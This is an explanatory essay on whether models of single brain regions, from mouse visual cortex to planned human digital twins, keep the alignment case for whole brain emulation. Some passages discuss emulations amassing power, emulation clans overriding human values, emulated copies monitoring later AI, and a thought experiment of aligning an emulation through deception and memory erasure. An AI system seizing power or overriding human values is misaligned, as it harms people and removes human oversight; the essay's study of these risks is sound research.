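# Whether models of isolated brain regions keep the alignment rationale for brain emulation

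## Emulations, region-level brain models and alignment

Whole brain emulation is software that reproduces the working of one particular brain closely enough to behave as its owner would. Nobody has yet emulated a human brain, or even a mouse brain. The idea interests people who work on AI safety because a faithful copy of a person might have that person's motives and judgment, and so be safer than other kinds of AI (the *inheritance argument*). Neuroscientists have so far mostly built much smaller models. A *region-level model* is a detailed computational model of one brain area or circuit in isolation, and some of the most developed ones predict how cells in the mouse visual cortex respond to films. It is not obvious that an argument about copying people applies to a model of a piece of mouse cortex.

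*Alignment* means making an AI system pursue what people intend and value. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) surveys ways neuroscience might help make AI safer. It follows the AI company DeepMind in dividing technical AI safety into robustness, specification and assurance.

- Robustness is safe behaviour on inputs the system has not met before. A standard failure is the *adversarial example*, an input changed slightly on purpose so that a model misreads it: a photograph of a bus with a faint pattern added, say, which a person still sees as a bus and a classifier labels an ostrich.
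- Specification is getting a system to do what its makers mean and not merely what they wrote down. A program rewarded for its score in a boat-racing game may circle forever collecting points and never finish the race.
- Assurance is being able to check that the system works as intended, for instance by opening up a network and working out which internal features drive its answers.

A brain model could help with one of these without helping with the others. A network that sees as reliably as an animal does is more robust, but seeing well doesn't determine what people will use it for, or what it will pursue if somebody attaches it to an agent. Among their proposals, Mineault and colleagues list models of sensory systems under robustness alone, and they expect an effect on all three only from simulations that aim to emulate human minds with "all their safety-relevant properties".

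### What an emulation would have to copy

Asimov Press' essay *Building Brains on a Computer* describes the aim of brain emulation as replicating all the biological processes of a human brain on a computer. The emulated brain would have a virtual body and behave just as the original would. The first ingredient is a *connectome*, a map of the neurons in a piece of nervous tissue and their connections. According to the essay, emulation is impossible without one.

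A connectome is not enough for emulation, because it shows which cells connect to which but not how a given cell turns its inputs into firing. For biophysically detailed models, Mineault and colleagues therefore outline a programme that also includes recordings of neural activity and measurements of the electrical and biochemical properties of single neurons. Neuroscientists usually hold that memories and habits lie largely in the strengths of the connections between neurons (synapses), so an emulation of a particular person would also need that person's synaptic strengths rather than typical ones. To learn anything new, it would need the rules by which those strengths change. It would also need the chemical signals, such as dopamine and acetylcholine, that shift how whole regions respond.

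*Partial emulation* here means any software that reproduces some but not all of what a brain does, such as a region-level model or a crude simulation of an entire brain.

### Building a model of mouse visual cortex

*Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* (Wang, Fahey and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) describes the clearest example of a region-level brain model. The model covers mouse visual cortex, the part of the brain's outer sheet that processes input from the eyes. The researchers recorded about 135,000 neurons in 14 mice whose brain cells made a protein that glows when the cell is active. Each mouse stood on a treadmill with its head held still and watched film clips while a microscope filmed the glow through a small window in the skull. A camera tracked the eye and pupil, and a sensor measured running speed.

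The limits of these recordings also limit the model. The glow reflects firing indirectly and slowly, and the microscope sampled it between six and seven times a second. The protein appeared only in excitatory neurons (those that make other cells more likely to fire), so the data leave out inhibitory cells.

The network that Wang and colleagues fitted to these recordings has four parts. A perspective module uses the eye tracking to work out what the mouse could see of the screen. A modulation module continuously estimates how alert the mouse is from its running speed and pupil size. Both feed the core, which holds most of the network's capacity. The core applies filters that slide over space and time, followed by a recurrent stage that carries information from one frame to the next, and outputs a map of visual features. A readout for each neuron picks one place on that map and takes a weighted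 sum of the features there.

In outline, let $h(x, y, t)$ be the list of 512 feature values that the core computes for place $(x, y)$ at time $t$. The predicted response of neuron $i$ is then roughly

$$\hat r_i(t) \approx w_i \cdot h(x_i, y_i, t)$$

where $(x_i, y_i)$ is the centre of the patch of the visual scene that the neuron responds to and $w_i$ is its own set of 512 weights. Training adjusts all four parts together until the predicted responses come as close as possible to the recorded ones. The measure of error treats each response as a noisy count, and this choice mattered: it beat ordinary squared error by 9.6%, a bigger effect than removing either of the modules for eye position and alertness.

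The approach scales because visual neurons in different mice do similar things, so one core can serve them all, and only the readouts (with the small perspective and modulation modules) must be fitted to each animal. Wang and colleagues trained a shared core on more than 900 minutes of responses from about 66,000 neurons in eight mice, then froze it and fitted only the remaining parts to new mice. The resulting models needed less than half the recording time to match the accuracy of models trained from scratch. A *neural foundation model* is a large network pretrained on recordings from many brains and then adapted to new animals or tasks. A *sensory digital twin* is such a network fitted to one animal's neurons, so that it predicts how they respond to any stimulus.

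The team scored the twin by correlating its predicted responses to unseen films with the recorded responses, then dividing by an estimate of the best score any model could reach given the noise in the neurons. For one much-studied mouse, the median score was between 0.58 and 0.76, depending on the recording session. That is a strong result for the field, but the twin is still some way from a copy, since a correlation of 0.7 leaves about half of the predictable variation unexplained.

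The model's ability to generalize is probably more impressive. It was trained only on natural films, yet it also predicted responses to drifting stripes, flashing dots and moving noise. For the neurons most sharply tuned to the orientation of edges (11% of those tested), the preferred angle in the model differed from the angle measured in the animal by a median of 4 degrees. The readout weights also contained some anatomical information, although the model was trained without anatomical data. From the weights alone, a simple classifier sorted neurons into 11 cell types with 32% accuracy, against 9% by chance.

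Later work has focused on scale. Wang and colleagues attribute most of their gain in accuracy to more data, and Andreas Tolias, a senior author on the 2025 model, now leads a project to scale up further. According to Stanford's *The Enigma Project*, his team trains transformers (the type of network behind language models) with about one billion parameters on simultaneous recordings of neural activity, visual input and behaviour.

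### What such a model leaves out

The 2025 model's recurrent stage carries information across the frames of a film, but the model has no memory of a mouse's life, such as where it has lived or what has frightened it. Its core also combines data from eight mice, so it doesn't represent any single animal.

The model has no goals either. The team did not record from the *valuation system*, the prefrontal, striatal, limbic and deeper structures that together assign worth to options and drive action. In place of these structures, the model receives the real mouse's recorded running speed and pupil size, so the animal's arousal is supplied as an input. Removing the modulation module lowered accuracy by only 2.8%. Wang and colleagues state that their model covers parts of the mouse visual system "under passive viewing conditions", where the animal has nothing to decide.

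Models of brain regions usually don't learn after they are fitted, because their weights are then fixed. This is only a convention, however. Technology Networks' *Computational Model of the Brain Matches Animals in Learning* describes a model from Dartmouth, MIT and Stony Brook that did learn. The researchers built it from small circuits based on biological principles, joined these into larger regions and added the influence of acetylcholine. They gave it no data from animal experiments. When trained to sort patterns of dots into two categories, it learned with almost the same erratic progress as laboratory animals. So a partial emulation can learn a task, though this one did so as a generic brain, without any particular individual's history.

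### Coverage, detail and autonomy

Newspapers and press offices use "digital brain" and "digital twin" for very different things, and much of the confusion comes from conflating three largely independent properties. *Coverage* is how much of the brain a model includes. *Detail* is the size of its smallest unit, which may be a synapse, a neuron or a piece of tissue containing many thousands of neurons. *Autonomy* is whether the model can run on its own, producing its next state from its last one, or only returns a prediction when given a stimulus.

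| System | Coverage | Smallest unit | Runs on its own? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MICrONS | About a cubic millimetre of one mouse's visual cortex | Synapse | No, it is a dataset |
| 2025 foundation model | Parts of mouse visual cortex | Neuron | No, it needs a film and behavioural data |
| Fly connectome models | Whole fly brain | Neuron, with mapped synapses | Partly |
| Allen Institute and Fugaku simulation | Whole mouse cortex | Neuron, with simulated synapses | Yes |
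| Personal fMRI twins | Whole human brain | One of 90 regions | Yes |
| TRIBE v2 | Many human brain regions | Patch of tissue | No |
| Stanford Digital Brain (planned) | Whole human brain | Patch of tissue, perhaps finer | Not settled |

MICrONS is the most extreme example of mapping a small part of the brain in great detail. Bae, Baptiste and colleagues (2025), in *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex*, recorded an estimated 75,909 neurons in a single mouse as it watched films. They then removed the piece of cortex they had recorded, cut it into nearly 28,000 slices and imaged them with five electron microscopes for about six months. The reconstruction contains more than 200,000 cells and half a billion synapses, though people have checked only a subset of the neurons by hand. Asimov Press puts the whole mouse brain at 70 million neurons, so the team recorded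 roughly one in a thousand.

Wang and colleagues modelled the same mouse that was mapped in MICrONS. The map records the wiring of a cubic millimetre of the mouse's brain, but it is not a runnable simulation. Given a film, the model produces responses similar to those of the mouse's neurons, but its core is an ordinary artificial network that does not contain their wiring. Neither is an emulation of that cubic millimetre, because an emulation would have to produce the responses from the wiring.

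Models of fly brains are further along in this respect, mainly because fly brains are small. Bae and colleagues note that tools from their project helped others complete the wiring diagram of a whole adult fly brain, which has roughly 140,000 neurons. Modellers have since simulated that wiring with simplified neurons, activating chosen sensory cells to start the activity. These simulations cover the whole brain at the level of single neurons, which no mammal model based on a real animal's map does. But the neurons are heavily simplified because the map does not record how each cell behaves.

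With enough computing power, a model can combine coverage, single neurons and autonomy, provided it doesn't have to copy a particular brain. GEN's *Brain simulation* reports that the Allen Institute and partners used the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku to simulate a mouse cortex with almost ten million neurons, 26 billion synapses and 86 connected regions. No one has mapped an entire mouse cortex synapse by synapse, so the wiring has to come from general knowledge of how such tissue connects, not from any one mouse. Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute called the work a technical milestone, which seems right. It shows that computers can run a network of this size but leaves open whether the network does what a mouse's cortex does, so the number of neurons is a poor guide to how close anyone is to an emulation.

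### Models of the whole human brain

Researchers cannot open the skulls of healthy volunteers, so models of the human brain mostly rely on functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen as a sign of nearby neural activity. Even a good scanner can only resolve details down to about a millimetre, and a cubic millimetre of human cortex holds tens of thousands of neurons.

Coarse models can still be fitted to individual people. The Brighter Side of News' *Digital brain twins link aging and dementia with environmental conditions* describes simulations of 6,986 individuals in 16 countries. Each simulation has 90 connected regions, with one population of excitatory neurons and one of inhibitory neurons in every region. The researchers adjusted each simulation until its signals matched that person's resting scan. In a subset of 2,018 people, personal models matched the recorded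 activity 12% better on average than group models did. A 90-region model lacks whatever distinguishes one memory from another, and the article itself warns that the twins are not copies of thoughts or memories, even though they resemble emulations in representing particular people, covering the whole brain and running on their own. The article also notes that a simulation can reproduce a signal without identifying the process that produced it, which is true of every model of this kind.

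Meta's TRIBE v2, by contrast, pools data from many individuals. IBM's *The brain in the machine* explains that the model learns from brain recordings of people who watched films, listened to speech or read text. It then predicts the response across brain regions to new material, in some cases for people whose brains it was never trained on. This is the core-and-readout idea at human scale and low resolution. The model predicts only reactions, so it needs a film, speech or text as input, and its makers say that its predictions still need experimental tests.

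The most ambitious plan so far is the Stanford Digital Brain Project, which the university's Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute announced on 2 November 2026. Private donors are funding it, and Stanford has not disclosed the amount. According to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026), the team wants to collect about 14,000 hours of imaging from roughly 100 people over five years, or about 140 hours per person. By comparison, cbarbano's *open-fmind*, a public collection on Hugging Face, has 6,044 hours of fMRI from 11,379 people, or about half an hour each. Modeling a particular person requires data on the scale Stanford plans to collect from each participant, although the project's stated purpose is to build a general model for research and medicine.

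The plan combines two instruments, described in Chan's *University launches project to develop predictive models of the brain* (2026). A 7-tesla fMRI scanner is good at showing where brain activity happens but poor at showing when, while a helmet that senses the magnetic fields of active neurons (OPM-MEG) times activity to the millisecond but locates it poorly. The Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) sets out ten recording campaigns, each meant to add a domain of mental function to a single model. In the first, volunteers watch and listen to natural scenes, direct their attention, make memory judgments and describe what they experienced. The Slovene magazine Monitor's *Znanstveniki gradijo računalniški model človeških možganov* (2026) lists movement and decision-making among the later targets.

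The institute's boldest idea is its super-resolution hypothesis. A model that has to match fMRI, magnetic recordings and the person's behaviour all at once has fewer ways of being wrong than a model that matches only one of them. The institute hopes the model's internal activity will therefore be finer than either instrument can detect, and will rival recordings from electrodes inside the brain. It may, but the warning about signals and processes applies strongly here, because many different patterns of firing within a cubic millimetre could produce the same blood flow and the same magnetic field. The institute plans to test the model on conditions held out of training, on other groups' datasets and against simpler baselines, but only recordings from inside the skull could settle the claim about fine detail. The Transmitter reports that questions remain about the project's usefulness and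 feasibility. By Chan's account, as of 11 November the team was still waiting for an ethics board's approval to recruit volunteers.

If this approach works, it will capture activity in the valuation system, which the models of mouse visual cortex leave out. But it will measure that activity through blood flow and magnetic fields averaged over very many cells. A model can predict these signals while someone makes a choice without containing the circuits that made the choice.

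## Why a copied human mind was expected to be safer

The best-known version of the safety case comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who compared brain emulation with other routes to human-level AI in chapter 14 of *Superintelligence* (2014). He considered three possible advantages, which *Whole brain emulation*, a profile by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, adapts roughly as follows: an emulation might be easier to understand than other AI of similar ability, it might inherit human motives, and people might see it coming earlier. The model would have to meet very different requirements for each advantage to hold.

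People have a lot of practice at predicting other people, and that practice would carry over to an emulation that thinks like a person. But the practice is with whole people, and someone can know that a friend turns reckless after a drink without knowing anything about the friend's neurons. So this advantage applies only to a model that behaves like a complete person and hasn't been altered much. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group post on Bostrom's chapter, points out that people would have less idea how modified emulations would behave, and that engineers can design other kinds of AI to be understandable.

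Whether society gets advance warning of emulation depends on the route researchers take and hardly at all on what the model contains. 80,000 Hours expects researchers to emulate simple animals such as the roundworm *C. elegans* before they emulate people, which would give some warning. *Superintelligence 27* describes Bostrom's third advantage instead as a slower take-off (the passage from roughly human-level machines to far more capable ones), because emulations might be inefficient to run, or might be faster and more numerous than people without being much cleverer. The warning from animal emulation hasn't come yet. According to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a sceptical 2026 memo written with help from an AI model, neuroscientists have had the worm's complete connectome for nearly four decades, but the most advanced simulation of the worm can move about and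 can't learn.

Of the advantages Bostrom lists, inheriting human motives requires the most from the model. The model has to include whatever makes a person care about one thing more than another, and copy it accurately enough to preserve those preferences. This is also the only advantage that concerns the system's goals, and an AI that was easy to understand and arrived on schedule could still be hostile.

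### The inheritance argument step by step

Written out, the argument runs:

1. The causal organisation of a person's brain produces that person's motives and judgment.
2. A faithful emulation copies that organisation.
3. So a faithful emulation has that person's motives and judgment.
4. Human motives and judgment are safe enough.
5. So a faithful emulation is safe enough.

Step 1 is fairly uncontroversial as long as "organisation" is left vague. Drugs, hormones and injuries that change a brain can change what a person wants. The step doesn't need a theory of consciousness, because alignment depends on what a system aims at and does, whether or not it feels anything. People disagree about what the organisation consists of. Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) summarises two talks on this question. Barry Bentley reported that in *C. elegans*, synapses connect only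 about 1% of the pairs of neurons whose activity is correlated. Renaud Jolivet argued that brain modellers neglect glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, and that nobody yet understands how these cells compute. If they are right, step 1 still holds, but an emulation has to copy more features of the brain.

Most of the technical difficulty is in step 2. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, note that emulations mirror the brain's causal structure "to a selected level of detail". *Superintelligence 27* notes that inheriting human values might require higher fidelity than making an economically useful agent. An emulation could therefore do useful work but lack the character of the person it was copied from.

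The 2026 memo gives a reason to expect an emulation to differ from the person it copies. Researchers have a fairly good understanding of the biophysics that governs how a neuron responds to its inputs over milliseconds to seconds, but they know much less about the rules by which its synapses change over hours and days. Most simulations keep the synapses fixed, so at best they would behave plausibly for seconds or minutes. The slow rules also seem more delicate than the fast biophysics. Patients who lose a lot of brain tissue can still think and speak, whereas antidepressants alter emotional processing and lack of sleep badly impairs memory storage. An emulation with slightly wrong rules would probably be recognisable but altered, like someone after years on a drug. At worst, the memo suggests, uploading a person might produce someone "effectively drunk or insane".

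Researchers could test the copy against the original, but the scanning methods now in prospect destroy the brain, and a change of temperament may take months to show. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) compares 12 landmark simulations and finds that they model connectivity well but have had limited validation against behaviour. Restarting the emulation regularly from a saved copy would keep errors from building up, but it would also stop the emulation from learning anything lasting. In a 2011 talk, *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, Salamon mentioned the same technique, half joking, as a way for Big Brother to keep someone's goals from changing.

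The inheritance argument also requires the emulation to be a copy of a particular person. Bradley and Saad imagine an emulation called Emma, whose makers set many of her parameters to averages across the brains of thousands of volunteers. At first she is incoherent, with nothing clearly recognizable as beliefs or desires, and her makers tune her for the equivalent of several million years before she thinks clearly. She hasn't inherited anyone's character, so they still have to align her. They deceive her about whether she has escaped, erase her memory after bad choices and induce fear when she has unwanted thoughts. Bradley and Saad don't offer the story as a forecast, but use it to argue that aligning such a being could wrong it badly. The story is also a counterexample to the view that human brain architecture is enough for the inheritance argument.

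An emulation might become dangerous even if the copying were perfect. It is only certain to have the original's motives when it starts running, and 80,000 Hours doubts that they would last in a "weird, alien digital environment". AISafety.info's *What safety problems are associated with whole brain emulation?* warns that a fast emulation might amass a great deal of power, which has tended to corrupt people, and might struggle to deal with humans running at normal speed. Shulman (2010) argued in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* that evolution among emulations would favour groups of related copies whose members readily sacrifice themselves for the group. Such groups might override human values, though Shulman thought they might also help solve global coordination problems.

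Psychologists know something about how people change under pressure. In *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?*, Salamon proposed using that knowledge in advance to choose whom to emulate and to design institutions that reward emulations for behaving well. That seems sensible, but it works best where an emulation's life resembles a human one, and the worries about speed and copying concern ways in which the two differ.

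Step 4 is false of some people. 80,000 Hours notes that humans can be "untrustworthy, selfish, and cruel". Salamon told an audience in 2011 that emulations "have our values", but conceded, while showing a picture of marching soldiers, that this has downsides. Careful selection would keep out the worst candidates, but no candidate will have a track record as software that can copy itself.

### Safer than the alternatives

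The main reply to these objections is that an emulation only has to be safer than whatever people would build otherwise. In her talk, Salamon observed that values vary greatly across the animal kingdom and that the space of possible values looks much larger. Designing a powerful AI that would leave humanity intact therefore requires great precision, while a copied human at least starts with values somewhere near the right ones. AISafety.info reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, has also argued that emulations are probably safer, even if they are unlikely to come first.

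This argument is a good reply to the complaint that people are flawed, provided the copy is accurate. It is weaker against worries about fidelity, because we wouldn't know what to expect from a badly copied person either.

The comparison has also changed since 2011, when Salamon was comparing emulations with an AI whose values engineers would have to get right from scratch. The 2026 memo argues that language models trained on human writing already encode a rich model of human values. It adds that researchers can inspect these models much more closely than they can inspect people, and will have put far more work into aligning and testing them. Some of this is convincing, but a system can represent human values accurately without being motivated by them, and the inheritance argument was supposed to explain why an emulation would be. An emulation would also be software, so its makers could read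 every variable in it, although they might not know what the variables meant.

A further objection is that emulation would not be the end of the story. Either people or the emulations themselves would probably go on to build more capable AI, and the world would then face two dangerous transitions where it might have faced one. Let $a$ be the chance that AI goes badly if nobody builds emulations first. Let $e$ be the chance that the arrival of emulations goes badly, and $b$ the chance that the later AI goes badly if the world gets through the emulation stage. Leaving aside any effect on timing, emulations make the future safer if

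$$e + (1 - e)\,b < a$$

The case for emulation is much stronger for people who think that ordinary AI is likely to end in disaster, and 80,000 Hours and Bostrom both reach roughly this conclusion. The LessWrong discussion *What is the value of strategy vs. object-level progress* reports that a workshop held by the Singularity Institute, an early AI safety organisation, after its 2011 summit put the chance of a "win" at roughly 14% if AI built from scratch came first. If anything short of a win counts as going badly, then $a$ is 0.86. Suppose that emulations have a 20% chance of going badly. Emulation first is then the better order as long as the later AI has less than about an 82% chance of going badly, so emulations need to reduce the later risk only slightly. Someone who puts $a$ at only 20%, and the risk from emulations at 10%, needs them to bring the later risk down to about 11%, which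 is close to halving it.

*Superintelligence 27* lists several reasons from Bostrom's chapter to expect $b$ to be lower than $a$. The second transition should be less explosive, because emulations would already be numerous and fast when the new AI appeared. Controlling an AI is probably easier when the gap in ability between it and its controllers is small. And the group that leads in emulation might have enough of a head start to build AI without close rivals. Bostrom still concluded only that emulation probably lowers the risk of the first transition, and that the total risk is unclear once a second transition is included. He was also concerned that research on emulation might lead to neuromorphic AI, which borrows the brain's methods without copying any person's brain.

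### Emulated people as alignment researchers

Some people also hoped that emulations, if they were trustworthy, could do the safety research for later AI systems. Salamon reports that in an informal poll at the 2009 Singularity Summit, the vast majority of workshop participants thought emulation would allow a safer route to artificial general intelligence. She also suggested that many fast copies of emulations could monitor later AI systems that were less like people.

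In a 2011 talk that MIRI (2014), the renamed Singularity Institute, lists as joint work with Carl Shulman, Salamon used the atomic bomb to illustrate how much time emulation could add for safety work. The United States was about four years ahead of the next country in building the bomb. If a project with a similar lead developed emulations and ran them a thousand times faster than people, its researchers would have four thousand years of thinking time, which they could spend on careful safety measures. Salamon called emulation unstable, and a platform for building safe AI rather than a place to stop, because simulated researchers could also design AI faster than biological ones.

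A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of the 2011 workshop pointed out the plan's weak point, which is that if emulation gives safety researchers thousands of extra years, it gives their competitors the same, unless the safety researchers somehow control most of the emulations. Another replied that the race would at least be fairer than the present one, and that a group that dominated emulation would have no strong reason to rush to build AI. The lack of hurry is plausible for a single group with a secure lead, but several groups with emulations would still race each other, and they would do so faster than now.

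Cost may matter even more. The 2026 memo estimates that running one emulation in real time would take about 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, mainly because the state of all the synapses has to fit in memory. At $2 per chip per hour, that is $40,000 an hour. The memo also puts the maximum speed at roughly five times human speed. The simulation advances in steps of a tenth of a millisecond, and all the chips have to synchronise after each one. At ten times human speed they would have 10 microseconds per step, but the neuron calculations alone take about 11. At five times, there is time left for communication. At that speed, Salamon's four-year lead would give twenty years of thinking time instead of four thousand. Each hour of an emulated researcher's work would cost between $8,000 and $40,000, compared with perhaps $200 for a human senior professional.

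These are rough calculations for current hardware, and Salamon assumed far more spare computing power. Specialised chips or a more efficient way of modelling neurons could change the figures a lot. But someone who wants emulated researchers during a short critical period can't count on thousandfold speeds, and the same chips could instead run more than a thousand copies of a leading AI model.

A different proposal is to use emulations as deliberators, people with the time to think through what humanity should want. A high price matters less here because the point is to have a human doing the thinking, but fidelity matters more. The 2026 memo describes long reflection as the hardest case to emulate, speed up and validate. The emulation would have to model slow synaptic change correctly over years of subjective time, and nobody could tell by looking whether it had changed its mind for good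 reasons or had drifted.

### From the 2011 workshop to 2023

Participants in the 2011 workshop took a gloomy view of AI, but their best guess was that humanity should not accelerate the technologies behind brain emulation. They reached it through an exercise with many acknowledged shortcomings. The deciding consideration was that accelerating this work would probably bring machine superintelligence sooner. Wiley (2019), in *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety*, summarises a Carboncopies Foundation workshop that interviewed Jaan Tallinn, Anders Sandberg and Ben Goertzel. By 2023 many researchers expected advanced AI much sooner than before, and participants at two workshops that year discussed whether brain technology could still help.

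*Distillation of Neurotech and Alignment Workshop January 2023* describes the first workshop, in January 2023, where 16 researchers spent two hours comparing six approaches. These included whole brain emulation, brain-computer interfaces that supply a reward signal to an AI, and "cyborgism", which merges human and machine thinking. Working groups ranked the approaches by feasibility and, separately, by how much each would affect alignment if it were guaranteed to succeed. The approaches with the highest potential impact were generally the least feasible and the slowest to develop. Cyborgism was the exception, with low feasibility but without correspondingly high impact. Participants agreed that emulation was among the most uncertain approaches, so it was presumably one of the high-impact, low-feasibility ones.

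That result deserves only modest weight. The participants chose their own groups, and each group ranked a single variable, so the feasibility ranking reflects the views of a few people. A high impact score also does not test the inheritance argument, because participants were told to assume success when judging impact.

Thirty researchers attended the second workshop in Oxfordshire in May. Foresight Institute made the inheritance argument there, introducing emulation as a way to make software intelligence that is "human-aligned simply by being based directly on human brains". The organisers wrote that the strategy could work only if advanced AI was not extremely close, a concerted effort could speed emulation up considerably, and that effort did not create other risks or ethical problems. Participants again raised the hope that emulated people might help solve alignment and the fear that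 understanding human cognition would speed up AI.

Participants at the workshop disagreed widely about feasibility. Robert McIntyre of the brain-preservation company Nectome discussed uploading a human brain within five years, and thought a scan of every synapse could take a year and cost less than $100 million. The 2026 memo estimates that a one-year scan would cost several billion dollars with an optimised version of today's methods. Another group at the workshop, which wanted to include glia and signalling outside synapses, expected a complete model to take fifty years.

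## Where motives and judgment sit in the brain

The inheritance argument requires anyone who copies only part of the brain to know which parts produce motives and judgment. The makers of a complete emulation don't need to know this, because they would copy the whole brain. A model of visual cortex might hold a small share of a person's motives if motives depended about equally on every patch of brain tissue, but it might hold almost none if they depend mostly on the valuation system.

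Neuroscientists have two main ways to find out where motives and judgment sit in the brain. They can record from a region while an animal or a person makes a choice, and see how much they can infer about the choice from the activity. Or they can study what changes when injury, disease or an experimenter puts the region out of action. The two methods give quite different results, and much of the disagreement about whether motives are "distributed" comes from confusing one kind of result with the other.

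### One choice in the valuation system

Suppose a woman finds a wallet containing £200 and an identity card, and she can return it or keep it. Neuroscientists developed the simplified textbook account below largely from studies of rats and monkeys choosing between amounts of food or juice. Nobody has recorded from all the brain structures it describes in a person deciding what to do with a wallet.

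Her visual cortex and the neighbouring parts of her temporal lobes identify the leather, the banknotes and the stranger's face. The amygdala, a cluster of cells deep in each temporal lobe, links sights and sounds with the good or bad things that have accompanied them before. Most people have come to associate banknotes with pleasant things and being caught with someone else's property with unpleasant ones. Signals from the amygdala reach the striatum and the frontal lobes, where they influence her choice. They also reach the hypothalamus and brainstem, where they change her heart rate and make her sweat.

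The hypothalamus, at the base of the brain, regulates bodily needs such as food, water and warmth. It responds to hormones and nutrients in the blood, and its output changes how rewarding things are. For example, hunger makes a meal more rewarding, and probably also the money to buy one.

Dopamine neurons in the midbrain fire more when things turn out better than expected and less when they turn out worse, a signal called a *reward prediction error*. An unexpected £200 would make them fire more. They release dopamine throughout the striatum and much of the frontal lobes, where it makes energetic action more likely and changes the strength of recently active connections. How this episode turns out therefore affects what she does with the next wallet.

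The striatum, a large structure beneath the cortex, receives this dopamine along with input from most of the cortex. Over years of learning, its connections come to favour certain actions in certain situations. Its output passes through the pallidum and thalamus back to the frontal cortex and helps release one action while holding back others. If she has returned lost property before and was glad she did, looking for the owner's address will come more readily than pocketing the cash.

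The orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes, tracks what each option would bring as things stand now. If a woman who has found a wallet on a bench sees its owner hurrying back, the likely result of keeping it changes at once, and she doesn't have to learn this by trial and error. The neighbouring ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC), in the lower middle part of the frontal lobes, seems to put the money, the owner's distress, her own likely guilt and other very different considerations on a common scale so that she can compare them. Researchers disagree on where the border between the two areas lies, and injuries usually affect some of both.

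These structures connect in loops and work at the same time, not one after another as this account suggests. For example, *Signaling Incentive and Drive in the Primate Ventral Pallidum for Motivational Control* reports that neurons in the ventral pallidum signalled the size of an expected reward about 115 milliseconds after a cue, while neurons in part of the striatum took about 225 milliseconds. The pallidum is supposed to come after the striatum, so at least some of its information must arrive by another route.

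### Adults with prefrontal damage

In *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements* (2007), Koenigs, Young and colleagues tested six adults with damage to the vmPFC on both sides of the brain. Four had suffered a burst aneurysm, and surgeons had removed a tumour from the other two. The researchers compared them with 12 healthy people and 12 patients whose brain damage had spared the areas thought to matter for emotion.

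The six had generally intact intellects, and one had an IQ of 143. But all six had abnormally weak skin conductance responses (small changes in sweating) to emotionally charged pictures. A neuropsychologist who didn't know the study's hypotheses rated their capacity for empathy, embarrassment and guilt, based on clinical interviews and family reports. Five were severely impaired in all three, and the sixth was mildly to moderately impaired.

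Each participant read 50 short scenarios and said whether they would take a certain action. Eighteen scenarios had no moral content. Eleven were "impersonal" dilemmas, such as whether to divert a runaway boxcar away from five people and towards one. The remaining 21 were "personal", such as whether to push someone off a bridge to stop the boxcar. The groups gave similar answers to the non-moral and impersonal scenarios, but the vmPFC patients said yes to the personal ones more often.

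The whole difference came from 13 personal scenarios on which ordinary people disagree, such as whether to smother one's baby to save a group of people. On these, the odds of a yes were 4.7 times as high for the vmPFC patients as for healthy people, and 5.4 times as high as for the other brain-damaged patients. Odds are the chance of a yes divided by the chance of a no, so if healthy people said yes half the time, the vmPFC patients would say yes about 82% of the time. In the other eight personal scenarios, such as abandoning a baby to avoid the burden of caring for it, the vmPFC patients always said no, as almost everyone else did.

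The patients evidently still knew moral rules. Koenigs and colleagues suggest that, without the usual emotional reaction to harming someone, the patients relied on explicit rules about maximising welfare and not hurting people. These rules lead them to judge selfish harm as most people do, but the patients lack the aversion that keeps many people from approving of harming one person to save several.

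The study included only six patients with vmPFC damage, the statistical evidence is modest (p-values of 0.05 and 0.02 for the scenarios that divide people), and the scenarios were hypothetical. It also doesn't show that the patients' judgment got worse, since many moral philosophers would choose to push too. People with this damage are not simply unemotional. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some money, and the other can accept or leave both with nothing. Patients with vmPFC damage reject unfair offers unusually often, which Koenigs and colleagues attribute to poorly controlled frustration.

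The main result has held up reasonably well. *Practical Implications of Empirically Studying Moral Decision-Making* cites two further studies in which patients with vmPFC damage were more willing to harm one person to benefit several. It also cites an experiment in which healthy people with stronger skin responses to such dilemmas were less willing to endorse harm, while the patients showed no such response before endorsing it. According to *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Damage*, these patients also judge actions mainly by their results and neglect the intention. For example, a failed poisoning attempt would seem less wrong to them than to most people.

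*A neuroanatomical and cognitive model of impaired social behaviour in frontotemporal dementia* describes the same gap between knowing and doing in other patients, people with orbitofrontal damage who know social norms but behave inappropriately. They also do badly at reversal learning, in which the previously rewarded option stops being rewarded and they have to switch. They understand the rules but don't adjust properly to the new rewards and punishments. If one of these patients found the wallet, they could probably explain why people ought to return lost property, but it is less certain that they would return it.

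### Damage in early childhood

Children who suffer vmPFC damage may not properly learn the moral rules that people injured as adults had decades to learn beforehand. *The Psychosocial Impact of Neurobehavioral Disability* describes the best-known report, in which Anderson and colleagues (1999) followed up two people, aged 20 and 23, who had vmPFC injuries in early childhood. Both lacked empathy and behaved amorally, although their basic intellectual abilities were normal. They also reasoned poorly about moral problems described in words, unlike most patients injured as adults.

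Two patients can't establish a general rule, and a childhood brain injury also changes how other people treat the child. But the same review cites two other groups who also found that earlier damage tends to harm general cognition less, and social and moral reasoning more, than later damage does. *Behavioral effects of congenital ventromedial prefrontal cortex malformation* (Boes, Grafft and colleagues, 2011) describes a 14-year-old boy with psychiatric and neurological problems whose left vmPFC had never formed normally.

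The effects of frontal lobe damage also depend on its location. *Prefrontal damage in childhood and changes in the development of personality* summarises cases in which early injuries to the upper, outer part of the frontal lobe mostly impaired planning and self-control. These injuries were less disabling than injuries to orbitofrontal and ventromedial areas, which disrupted social development. Some effects appeared only years later, when people expected more of the child.

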